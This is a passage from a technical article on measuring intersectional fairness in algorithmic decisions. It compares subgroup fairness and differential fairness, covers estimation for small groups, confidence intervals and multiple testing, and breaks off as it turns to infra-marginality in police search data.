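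Multiplying out gives the difference between $P(g)\,P(\text{accepted})$ and $P(g \text{ and accepted})$, which Němeček and colleagues call an independence gap. It compares the share of people who are both in the group and accepted with the share expected if membership and acceptance were unrelated. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *COVariance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* that a version for sorting people into clusters equals a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Multiplying the weighted gap by the population size gives how many acceptances the group has above or below what it would have at the overall rate. For example, a gap of 0.007 in a population of 10,000 means 70 more or 70 fewer acceptances.

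### Why Kearns and colleagues multiply by group size

An auditor usually draws conclusions about a population from a sample, and rates in small groups are unreliable. Multiplying a group's gap by the group's share of the sample shrinks the error along with the gap. In a sample of 10,000 people, for example, one different decision in a group of four would change that group's acceptance rate by 25 percentage points but its weighted gap by only about 0.0001.

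Kearns and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted gap in the sample differs from the true one, for every group and every system under consideration, by no more than roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_H+d_G)\log m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of people in the sample, while $d_H$ and $d_G$ are the VC dimensions of the possible systems and the possible groups. The VC dimension is a number that expresses how varied a class of rules is. Group sizes don't appear in the formula at all. The number of groups matters surprisingly little, too. With $d$ two-valued attributes, the sample needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to $d$, so going from 10 attributes to 20 doubles the sample but multiplies the number of full combinations by 1,024.

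No guarantee could cover every conceivable group. As Kearns and colleagues point out, a critic could accuse any imperfect system of unfairness to "the people it got wrong", a group that the critic can only define after seeing the mistakes. They therefore restrict their method to groups that are large and simple enough. A single number, $\gamma$, determines both which groups are small enough for the auditor to overlook and which gaps are small enough to tolerate.

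Foulds and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for unweighted rates, but $m$ then counts only the members of the group in question. A group that makes up 1% of a sample of 10,000 has only 100 members, so the margin of error is about ten times as wide. They accept the wider margin in exchange for removing the weight.

### A 70-point gap that almost disappears

To show what the weight does, Foulds and colleagues imagine a system that accepts 80% of a majority group and 10% of a minority group. If the minority's share of the population is $p$, the overall acceptance rate is $0.8-0.7p$. The minority's rate is $0.7(1-p)$ below this, and multiplying by the minority's share gives

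$$\gamma=0.7\,p\,(1-p).$$

The majority's weighted gap is the same, because its rate is $0.7p$ above the overall rate and its share is $1-p$. The ratio-based measure, $\epsilon$, does not depend on group sizes. The majority is eight times as likely to be successful, so $\epsilon=\ln 8=2.08$ for any $p$.

| Minority's share of the population | $\gamma$ | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |
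| 5% | 0.033 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 25% | 0.131 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 |

The system treats each member of the minority the same way in every row, but $\gamma$ is 25 times larger in the last row than in the first. By comparison, a second system that accepts 50% of men and 47% of women, in a population with equal numbers of each, has a $\gamma$ of 0.0075, slightly worse than in the first row.

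Foulds and colleagues calculated the weighted gap for each group in the Adult census data and found that it tended to rise with the group's size. Since $\gamma$ is the largest of these values, a small group will rarely determine it.

### Minimal justice

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) proposes a requirement called *minimal justice*, which forbids a lower standard of fairness for some groups than for others, especially groups that have historically faced discrimination. Minimal justice requires only that disadvantaged groups get at least as much weight as everyone else. This demands less than prioritarianism, a view in moral philosophy that would give these groups extra weight because it holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are.

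Subgroup fairness doesn't give small groups the same standard as large ones. The largest gap allowed for a group is $\gamma$ divided by the group's share of the population. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the limit is 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, 10 points for a group of 10%, and 50 points for a group of 2%. A group below 1% has no protection, because its limit is above 100 points and no gap can be that large. Himmelreich and colleagues note that a system could be wrong about every member of such a group, right about everyone else, and still pass.

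For acceptance rates, the groups left unprotected can be even larger. If a system accepts 20% of all applicants, a group with no acceptances is only 20 percentage points below the overall rate. At the same tolerance of 0.01, the system could reject every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because keeping a group of 1% within 10 points of the overall rate would take a $\gamma$ of 0.001, which would also require women to be within 0.2 points of that rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) objects that scaling by size still requires the auditor to fix a threshold in advance, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size instead.

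Himmelreich and colleagues make a related criticism of Molina and Loiseau's definition, which ignores a fraction of comparisons between groups. They say the definition is inconsistent because it presents fairness as equality but allows severe discrimination against a small number of people. They find no such inconsistency in differential fairness.

### How more data can turn a pass into a fail

They also require *incentive compatibility*, meaning that a measure of fairness shouldn't give an organization a reason to avoid collecting data or to make predictions it knows are wrong.

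In the paper's example, a model scores 0.85 overall on a performance measure such as accuracy, but only 0.15 for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is $0.7\times0.01=0.007$. The organization then collects more data on this group until it makes up 20% of the total. The weighted gap is now $0.7\times0.2=0.14$, though the paper misprints it as 0.014. With any tolerance between 0.007 and 0.14, the model passes before the data collection and fails afterwards, even though its score for the group hasn't changed. The example ignores the effect of the added data on the overall score, which would fall to about 0.72. Accounting for that gives a weighted gap of 0.11, which makes little difference to the argument.

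Himmelreich and colleagues tested this on standard fairness datasets. They picked groups that made up no more than 10% of a dataset and included 10% of a group's members, then 20%, and so on up to all of them, training a new model and calculating the weighted gap in accuracy each time. On Adult and on a bank's customer data, the gap rose for every small group as more of its members were included. The results were less consistent on a medical survey and on the passenger list of the *Titanic*, but the gap rose at least initially for nearly all the small groups. When they instead varied the size of the whole dataset, keeping each group's share about the same, the weighted gap stayed level on Adult and tended to fall on the other three. The measure therefore discourages an organization from collecting extra data on one small group, but not from collecting more data on everyone.

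A defender of subgroup fairness has a fairly good reply. In the definition, $P(g)$ is the group's share of the population, and Kearns and colleagues assume that the data are a random sample. An organization that collects extra records on one group could still use the group's true share when calculating $\gamma$, which would largely remove the perverse incentive. The objection from minimal justice would remain, because a group that really is 1% of the population would still get a lower standard of protection.

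Differential fairness can also create bad incentives. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that an organization can improve its score on demographic parity by knowingly making wrong predictions, and $\epsilon$ also compares outcome rates regardless of whether the decisions were correct.

### Training systems against each measure

Foulds and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure affects how small groups fare when it guides a system's training. They trained small neural networks to predict high incomes on Adult and reoffending on COMPAS. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its prediction errors. They added a penalty for unfairness, so that the network minimized

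$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\max(0,\ \epsilon-\epsilon_1),$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the target and $\lambda$ determines how much fairness counts. For comparison, they trained other networks with $\gamma$ in place of $\epsilon$, and others with no penalty. The intersectional groups combined race, gender and nationality on Adult, and race and gender on COMPAS.

The method requires a penalty that changes smoothly as the network changes. Yes-or-no decisions don't change smoothly, so the penalty used the network's average predicted probability for each group. The table gives $\epsilon$ for both these probabilities and the resulting decisions, with the fairness target set to zero.

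| Dataset and penalty | Accuracy | $\epsilon$, probabilities | $\epsilon$, decisions | $\gamma$, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: none | 0.839 | 1.646 | 2.115 | 0.040 |
| Adult: on $\gamma$ | 0.835 | 1.334 | 1.843 | 0.017 |
| Adult: on $\epsilon$ | 0.811 | 0.428 | 1.602 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS: none | 0.700 | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS: on $\gamma$ | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.825 | 0.017 |
| COMPAS: on $\epsilon$ | 0.686 | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.015 |

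The penalty on $\epsilon$ lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on Adult and 1.4 on COMPAS. Foulds and colleagues call these losses modest, but the F1 score on Adult fell further, from 0.602 to 0.470. This score reflects how many high earners the network finds and how often it is right when it predicts a high income.

On COMPAS, the penalty worked for decisions as well as probabilities. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.207, no group was more than 1.23 times as likely as another to get either prediction. On Adult, the penalty worked much less well for decisions. The largest ratio between groups fell from 5.2 to 1.5 when measured with probabilities, but only from 8.3 to 5.0 when measured with decisions, so one group was still about five times as likely as another to get some prediction.

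Such a difference can arise because equal averages don't guarantee equal decisions. Suppose the average probability of a high income is 20% in each of two groups. If everyone in the first group has a probability of 20%, nobody passes a cut-off of 50%. If a fifth of the second group have a probability of 100% and the rest have zero, a fifth pass. The decisions of a system trained in this way therefore need a separate check.

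Islam and colleagues repeated the experiment on data held out from training and added two larger datasets, one on 171,000 patients and one on 2.3 million mortgage applications. Accuracy fell from 0.831 to 0.795 on Adult and by just over 4 points on each of the new datasets, but didn't fall on COMPAS. On Adult, $\epsilon$ fell from 1.591 to 0.305. These values again come from probabilities, so they don't show whether the decisions on Adult became any more equal than in the first experiment.

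In the first table, the penalty on $\epsilon$ gave better values of $\gamma$ than the penalty on $\gamma$ itself, but this advantage disappeared in the repeat, which used more careful tuning. The penalty on $\gamma$ then gave the lowest $\gamma$ on Adult (0.001, against 0.007 for the penalty on $\epsilon$), and the two tied on COMPAS.

**Results by group size.** In the first experiment, Foulds and colleagues also examined each COMPAS group separately. The penalty on $\epsilon$ reduced unfairness for groups of all sizes, by either measure. The penalty on $\gamma$ did not reduce even the weighted gaps of small groups, and in the later experiment it made very small groups worse off by both measures. Only the largest weighted gap affects this penalty, so a small group's gap can grow without increasing it. In all four datasets, a group defined by a single attribute determined the final $\gamma$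 of the networks trained to reduce $\gamma$.

These results by group size are the best evidence that the weight matters in practice as well as in invented examples. However, they come from a single team that was comparing its own measure with a rival. The team also trained the rival networks with its own method instead of the algorithm that Kearns and colleagues designed.

**The Gini comparison.** The team also used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to see how evenly each measure spreads its attention. Each intersectional group $i$ gets its own value $F_i$, which is either its largest log ratio with any other group or its weighted gap. The coefficient is

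$$G=\frac{1}{2\mu}\sum_i\sum_j P(s_i)\,P(s_j)\,|F_i-F_j|,$$

where $P(s_i)$ is the group's share of the population and $\mu$ is the average value. It is 0 if all groups have the same value. For the recorded outcomes in each dataset, Islam and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Gini for $\epsilon$ | Gini for $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.151 | 0.376 |
| Adult | 0.099 | 0.256 |
| Patients | 0.113 | 0.311 |
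| Mortgages | 0.073 | 0.423 |

They take the lower Gini coefficients for $\epsilon$ as a sign that it includes minorities more fully. But the coefficient for $\epsilon$ would be low on any data. The overall $\epsilon$ is the distance, on a logarithmic scale, between an outcome's highest and lowest rates. Every group is at least half that distance from one end, so its own value is at least half the overall $\epsilon$. No group's value can therefore be more than twice another's, which means the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.172. The comparison can also miss the problem with $\gamma$ entirely. In the example with acceptance rates of 80% and 10%, the two groups have equal weighted gaps, so the Gini coefficient for $\gamma$ is 0 even when the minority is 1% of the population.

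### When weighting by size makes sense

Researchers still use the weight, mostly for the reason Kearns and colleagues gave. If the overall acceptance rate is 50%, a group with one member has an unweighted gap of 50 points whatever the system decides. Lee and colleagues keep the weight so that tiny groups can't dominate the result. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which is about making closed language models fairer, applies a similar weight to false positive rates for online comments that mention one or more religions. Němeček and colleagues chose subgroup fairness partly because it can handle sparse data. They concede that neglecting small groups is a weakness when trying to reduce intersectional bias, but see value in checking all the groups that can be checked.

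Weighting groups by size also helps when someone else chooses the groups. An opponent who can search through millions of combinations will almost certainly find a tiny group with an extreme rate, even if the system is fair, but the weight ensures that this group has little effect on the result. The weight matters much less when an auditor fixes a short list of groups in advance, and there is little statistical reason to use it if each group has enough members for a reliable estimate.

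There is also an ethical argument for the weight, which Foulds and colleagues raise themselves. Total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of everyone's well-being, could justify helping a large group at the expense of a small one. In a population of a million, the 3-point gap between men and women leaves women with 7,500 fewer acceptances than they would have at the overall rate, while the 70-point gap leaves a minority of 10,000 people with 6,930 fewer. Someone who wants to correct as many decisions as possible could reasonably start with the women.

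Foulds and colleagues reply that total utilitarianism can approve of situations where many people are badly off. A more direct reply is that each woman's chance of acceptance is 1.5 points below the overall rate, while each minority member's is 69 points below it. Anyone who thinks a heavy loss for a few people is worse than a slight loss for many will reject $\gamma$'s ranking. Foulds and colleagues claim only that subgroup fairness fails to express what intersectional scholars and activists mean by "fairness", and don't deny that it is a valid idea of fairness.

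Subgroup fairness is suitable for searching a very long list of combinations, and an auditor can then use an unweighted measure as the standard for a shorter list of groups they have good reason to protect.

### Small groups and disadvantaged groups

Islam and colleagues say that their method gives minority groups greater protection. They define minorities by population size, not by disadvantage or by a group's size in a particular dataset.

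Himmelreich and colleagues warn that a group may be small in the data but large in the population, and that data tend to underrepresent disadvantaged groups. At the General Motors plant in *DeGraffenreid*, for example, the share of Black women was under 2%, compared with nearly 22% in the metropolitan area. With a tolerance of 0.01, an auditor who took the group's share from the company's records would allow a gap of about 55 percentage points. Using the metropolitan share would reduce this to 4.5 points. An audit based on the company's records would therefore give Black women less protection because the company had excluded them in the past.

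The size weight does not disadvantage women, because they are a large group and so get a stricter limit than any small group. The worst-served group in a dataset may also be neither small nor disadvantaged. When Himmelreich and colleagues divided the people in the Adult dataset by race, sex and decade of age, their model was least accurate for the 4,256 white men in their fifties, at 80.2%. These men's incomes may be harder to predict.

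Removing the size weight gives every group the same standard, including small groups that are well off. This satisfies minimal justice and the part of requirement D about size. But neither $\epsilon$ nor an unweighted gap shows which groups face discrimination, so an auditor who wants to give those groups priority has to identify them from other evidence.

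## Estimating fairness when groups have few members

An unweighted measure applies the same standard to small groups as to large ones, but an auditor still has to find out whether a system meets that standard for each group. Himmelreich and colleagues consider six attributes relevant to discrimination in Europe. Three have two values each, gender has three, ethnic background has nine and nationality has twelve. Even without age, these attributes define $2^3 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592$ intersectional groups. An audit of 10,000 people would have fewer than four people per group on average. Rates in groups this small vary widely by chance, so a test for the worst-treated group will often pick out one that is not actually treated worst.

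### How chance makes a fair system look unfair

Suppose a system approves every applicant with a probability of 30%, and an auditor examines 32 groups of 50 people. The standard deviation of a group's observed rate is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/50} = 0.065$. In 32 draws from a bell curve, the highest is typically about 2.07 standard deviations above the average and the lowest is about as far below it, which gives

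$$0.3 \pm 2.07 \times 0.065 \approx 0.17 \text{ and } 0.43.$$

An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.17 and 0.44, so the lowest group's rate is about 39% of the highest group's. The system treats all the groups identically, but it fails the four-fifths rule, and its $\epsilon$ is about 0.93 instead of 0. The error shrinks slowly as groups grow, and each group would need about 800 members before the typical ratio reached 0.8.

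Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. When they divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences. The overstatement grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer members. An auditor could therefore conclude that a system is more unequal by language than by age simply because the data contain more languages than age bands.

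The cause is easiest to see in the variance of the groups' rates. If there are $K$ groups and $\sigma_k^2$ is the sampling variance of group $k$'s rate, then on average

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2.$$

In the example with 32 groups, the true variance is 0 and the second term is $0.3 \times 0.7/50 = 0.0042$. Subtracting an estimate of the second term removes the exaggeration.

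The problem returns when auditors calculate a margin of error. They often use the *bootstrap*, which means drawing many new samples from the data, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. Each new sample adds another layer of sampling error to the one in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no real differences between them, and the usual 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, even after the subtraction. When they subtracted both layers of error, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

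They then tested whether a model trained on the Adult census data correctly identified high earners at different rates across groups. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

The corrected variance is useful for comparing systems, but it can't establish that every group is protected, because it averages across groups and can hide a single outlying group that an intersectional test should detect. If one group out of 40 has a rate 50 percentage points below all the others, the standard deviation across groups is only about 8 points.

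### Smoothing the counts

Differential fairness has a further problem with small groups. If a group of five has no approvals, its observed rate is zero and $\epsilon$ is infinite. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, describe a simple remedy, *Dirichlet smoothing*, which adds $\alpha$ imaginary people to each outcome:

$$P(y \mid s) = \frac{N_{y,s}+\alpha}{N_s+|\mathcal{Y}|\,\alpha}.$$

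Here $N_{y,s}$ is the number of people in group $s$ who received outcome $y$, $N_s$ is the group's size, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outcomes. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the decision is yes or no, the group of five gets an estimated approval rate of $(0+1)/(5+2)$, or 14%.

The imaginary people represent a *prior*, an assumption about the rate before seeing the data. Half of them are approved and half refused, so smoothing pulls small groups towards 50%, whatever the rate in the population. If a system approves 5% of people in every group, a group of five will have no approvals 77% of the time. Even then, its smoothed rate will be 14%, while a large group's will stay near 5%. The small group will appear almost three times as likely to get approval, and $\epsilon$ will be at least 1.05 when it should be 0.

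An auditor could instead add two imaginary people with an approval rate of 5%. The estimate for the group of five would then be $0.1/7$, or 1.4%, less than a third of the population rate. The same five people therefore look favoured under one prior and disfavoured under the other. Němeček and colleagues warn that in audits with many attributes, $\alpha$ determines the smoothed $\epsilon$ and makes it uninformative. Anyone who uses smoothing should therefore report $\alpha$ and check whether other values would change the conclusion.

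### Borrowing information from related groups

A better prior uses data about similar people. When Foulds and colleagues divide the Adult training data by gender alone, the smallest group has 9,216 members. The smallest group has 963 members when they add nationality, and 5 when they add race as well. Those five people provide little evidence by themselves, but the data contain thousands who share their gender, race or nationality.

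Foulds and colleagues used several statistical models that predict outcomes from protected attributes. The one they recommend, a *hierarchical* logistic regression, works in two stages. It first predicts each group's rate by adding up an effect for each attribute value. It then lets the group's actual rate depart from this prediction:

$$\gamma_j \sim \text{Normal}(\beta^{\top} s_j + c,\ \sigma_2), \qquad P(y=1 \mid s_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j}}.$$

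The list $s_j$ records the group's attribute values, $\beta$ holds their effects, and $c$ is a constant. The model learns $\sigma_2$, the typical size of a departure from the prediction, from the data. A large group's estimate depends mostly on its own results, while a small group's estimate stays close to the prediction. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for $\epsilon$ as well as a single estimate.

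To test the models on sparse data, Foulds and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ from samples 1% of the size of each dataset. The table gives the average distance between these estimates and a benchmark from the full data.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.393 |
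| Bayesian neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |

The hierarchical model was much more accurate than raw counts on Adult, but its error of 0.341 in $\epsilon$ still means the ratio between groups is off by a factor of 1.4. The neural network did worse than raw counts on both datasets, so a more flexible model isn't necessarily better. The benchmark was the median of all the models' estimates, so the errors partly measure how much the models disagree.

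Two other tests avoid that weakness. In the first, Foulds and colleagues used the models to predict outcomes for new people. The hierarchical model was never the best, but it was the only one that always beat both raw and smoothed counts. In the second, they created partly artificial data for which they knew the true $\epsilon$. The hierarchical model and an average of several models came closest to it overall. On the artificial version of Adult, the range of values from smoothed counts did not include the true $\epsilon$.

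Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, extended the idea of borrowing information to accuracy and error rates. They studied a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Their audit sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were in the oldest age band, but only 6 Hispanic women in that band. Dividing the sample by race, age and gender gave 32 groups, a quarter of which had fewer than 10 patients.

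Their method starts with the observed rate $Z_a$ for each group $a$ and fits a regression by minimising

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1.$$

The list $\phi^a$ includes the group's race, age and gender, an indicator for that exact combination, and averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits. Dividing by the sampling variance $\sigma_a^2$ gives more weight to reliable rates. The penalty $\lambda$ limits effects that the data barely support. If $\lambda$ is zero, every group keeps its observed rate, and if $\lambda$ is very large, all groups get the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by testing predictions on parts of the data left out of the fit.

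They checked the estimates against the full set of 73,988 hospital admissions that the sample came from. The regression was much more accurate than observed rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, though two older statistical methods that pull estimates towards an average did about as well. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. This gain is useful but limited, roughly equivalent to having nine patients in a group instead of six.

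**Estimates can hide an exception.** Both methods assume that a group's rate resembles the rates of groups that share its attributes. But a system may treat one small group, such as Black women, worse than the separate effects of race and sex would predict. If the larger groups fit the additive pattern, the model will pull the small group's estimate towards that pattern. In a study of speech recognition, Herlihy and colleagues found that their regression moved the estimates for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, Black men and white women, towards the average. Estimates like these can understate extreme rates, although raw rates tend to exaggerate them.

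Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a system might learn patterns for Black women from data on Black men, but only in specific circumstances and with care. An auditor can avoid hiding exceptions by reporting each group's raw rate next to the model's estimate. A large difference between the two is a reason to collect more data on that group.

The speech study also shows how easily an auditor can overstate the amount of evidence. It had 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers, and clips from one speaker tend to have similar error rates. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence of an effect specific to combinations of race and gender. After they averaged the results for each speaker, the evidence supported separate effects of race and gender but no additional effect of the combination. The number of speakers is therefore a better guide than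 the number of clips to how much the data can establish.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Better estimates still leave many groups with wide margins of error, and the auditor must decide what to conclude about them. Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests based on the usual confidence limits for a rate. If a system has accuracy $m$ for a group of $n$ people, the limits are

$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

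The *optimist* presumes that the system is fair and fails it only if the upper limit for some group is below the required accuracy. The *pessimist* presumes that the system is unfair and passes it only if the lower limit for every group is above the required accuracy.

For a group of 20 people and an accuracy of 70%, the limits are 87% and 53%. If the required accuracy is 75%, the optimist passes the system and the pessimist doesn't. They would disagree about any requirement between 53% and 87%, so within that range the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. With 1,000 people, they would disagree only about requirements between 68% and 72%. The court in *Moore* in effect took the optimist's side when it declined to find a discriminatory effect because the numbers of Black women were so small.

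An optimistic standard might give an organization a reason to avoid collecting data, since unfairness to a group can rarely be proved when the data include few of its members. Himmelreich and colleagues tested for this in 18 standard datasets. As in their test of subgroup fairness, they added the members of one group in stages, this time choosing the group that determined the result. Both the optimist's and the pessimist's limits tended to rise as more people were added, so they found no sign of a bad incentive. But they measured accuracy partly on people whose records they had used for training, and models are usually more accurate for such people. This may explain some of the rise, so the result is weak evidence about audits on new data.

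Both tests check whether a system works well enough for each group, not whether it works equally well for all of them. If the required accuracy is 70%, a system that is 95% accurate for white men and 75% accurate for Black women could pass both. To test for equality, an auditor can calculate a confidence interval for the ratio between two groups' rates. Suppose a system approves 6 of 20 people in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another. The observed ratio is 0.6, but the usual 90% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.05, so the data are consistent with both a severe violation of the four-fifths rule and no difference between the groups.

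The simple formula for the limits fails in very small groups. In one dataset, it gave a group with a single member a lower limit of −0.11, which is impossible for an accuracy. For five people with no approvals, it gives limits of 0 and 0, as if the rate were certain. An exact calculation sets the upper limit at $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%, so five refusals rule out only approval rates higher than that.

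### Testing many groups at once

The tests also become less reliable as the number of groups grows. If an auditor tests 32 separate groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. With 2,592 groups, the auditor should expect about 130 false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this problem by dividing the 5% among all the groups. For 32 groups, it widens the limits for the group of 20 from 0.53–0.87 to 0.40–1.00.

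This is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because the results for women, Black women and Black women under 25 tend to rise and fall together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for the overlap. In simplified form, their method has four steps:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement.
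2. For each group, calculate how far its new rate is from its original rate, and scale the result so that groups of different sizes are comparable.
3. Record the largest of these values.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the number that is higher than 95% of the recorded values.

The final number sets the margin of error for every group. Because it comes from the largest error in each round, all the bounds should hold together in 95% of audits if the samples are large.

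Subgroup fairness multiplies each group's gap by the group's size to keep unreliable rates from dominating. Cherian and Candès instead allow the same gap for every group and express the uncertainty as a wider bound. For groups above a chosen size, which is 1% of the data in their experiments, halving the group's share makes the bound about 1.4 times as wide. Below that size, halving the share makes the bound four times as wide, so the method will rarely certify that a system treats a tiny group well.

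Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying that a system is acceptable for a group and flagging a group that the system may harm. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, while for flags they limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

They applied the second method to COMPAS data on 6,781 defendants, with about 50 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people wrongly labelled high-risk among those who didn't reoffend, was more than 5 percentage points above average. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among Black defendants, it traced the high rates to the younger ones, which a comparison by race alone could not have done.

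The guarantees are weaker in small samples. In simulations with 100 observations, bounds that should all have held 90% of the time did so only 82% to 84% of the time. The method also failed to certify many groups that met the standard. In one simulation, it certified 15% of those groups with 100 observations and 74% with 1,600.

Records without known outcomes may help auditors estimate error rates for small groups. A hospital knows at once whom its system selected for follow-up care, but it can count the system's mistakes only after learning who returned. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that estimates the missing outcomes and combines them with the known ones. This could make estimates of error rates more precise, but it doesn't help with selection rates, which an auditor can already calculate from the decisions.

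### Searching for the group with the largest gap

Instead of testing a fixed list of groups, an auditor can search all the combinations of attribute values for the largest gap. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, propose a measure for this purpose. It compares each group's share of the people a system accepts with its share of the people the system rejects:

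$$\text{MSD}=\max_S\,\bigl|P(S\mid\text{accepted})-P(S\mid\text{rejected})\bigr|.$$

If Black women make up 10% of those accepted and 25% of those rejected, their discrepancy is 0.15. The maximum covers partial combinations of attributes, such as all women, as well as full ones.

As with subgroup fairness, the data needed for a given precision grow only in proportion to the number of attributes. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the true maximum is no more than

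$$4\sqrt{\frac{2p+\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

above the one in the sample, where $p$ is the number of two-valued attributes and $N$ is the number of people in the smaller of the two pools. For 10,000 people in each pool and a probability of 95%, this margin is 0.107 with 5 attributes and 0.140 with 10.

However, even the smaller margin is too wide to protect small groups. Suppose a system accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them. The group's share is 0% among the accepted and 2% among the rejected, so its discrepancy is only 0.02. Reducing the margin to 0.02 with 5 attributes would require about 290,000 people in each pool. Actual errors will usually be smaller than the formula's margin, but a low result is still weak evidence that a group of this size is treated fairly.

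In their 2026 paper on mixed-integer optimisation, a method that finds the worst combination without checking each one, Němeček and colleagues proved that a group's discrepancy equals its weighted gap from subgroup fairness divided by $P(\text{accepted})\times P(\text{rejected})$. This divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is always the worst under both measures. Maximum subgroup discrepancy therefore gives small groups as little weight as subgroup fairness does.

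Such a search is most useful for finding groups to examine more closely. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, can either search for the group with the largest discrepancy or test one named group against a tolerance. An auditor should not use the same people's data to find a group and then test it, because a search tends to pick groups whose results look extreme by chance. When there is no fixed list of groups, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, finding groups with one part and testing them with the other.

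### What to report

For every group on its list, an audit should report the number of people behind each rate, an interval that allows for the number of groups tested, and whether the data were sufficient to reach a verdict. For error rates, this number is smaller than the whole group. A false rejection rate, for example, depends only on the qualified members. If the auditor used smoothing or a statistical model, the report should also give the raw counts and the assumptions.

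The invented example below applies these rules to a system that should approve at least 24% of each group. The intervals use a Bonferroni correction for four groups, and the last one comes from an exact calculation.

| Group | Approved | Rate | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 of 900 | 30% | 27% to 33% | Meets the standard |
| 2 | 60 of 400 | 15% | 11% to 19% | Falls short |
| 3 | 6 of 30 | 20% | 4% to 36% | Could not be assessed |
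| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 58% | Could not be assessed |

Reporting the last two groups separately, rather than passing or failing them, avoids treating a lack of evidence as evidence of fairness or unfairness. Herlihy and colleagues did this with one of their own results. They detected no differences between groups in how often their hospital model missed patients who later returned, but concluded that the samples were too small to tell, not that the model performed equally well for everyone.

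The report should also list any groups that the auditor left out or merged into a category such as "other", including those with no members in the data, and state how many more people would be needed to assess each one. If group 3's approval rate stayed at 20%, the auditor would need data on about 500 members to show that the rate falls short of 24%. An organization may be able to reach that number by combining several years of decisions or collecting more data, within legal limits on sensitive information. Until then, it can't claim that the system is fair to that group.

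## Deciding which group differences to correct

With enough data, an auditor can establish that outcome rates differ between groups, but not whether anyone should change those rates. Supporters of requirement E would correct differences that come from structural oppression, while supporters of infra-marginality would judge people by the risk or merit they have now. They disagree partly about facts and partly about which institutions owe what to whom.

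### Thresholds and infra-marginality

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied how police decide whether to search drivers they have stopped. In their model, officers search a driver whose chance of carrying contraband is above a threshold. A lower threshold for one race counts as discrimination, because officers then search drivers of that race on weaker evidence.

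Researchers cannot observe these thresholds directly, so they usually compare search rates or *hit rates*, the share of searches that turn up contraband. Both comparisons can mislead. Suppose every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, every Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search but only 50% of the Black drivers. The lower hit rate suggests a lower threshold for Black drivers, although officers use the same threshold for everyone.

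The hit rate misleads because it averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, while a difference in thresholds affects only people near the margin. This problem is called infra-marginality. Search rates have a similar weakness because they depend on both the threshold and how many people in each group are above it.

Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and the distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

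| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
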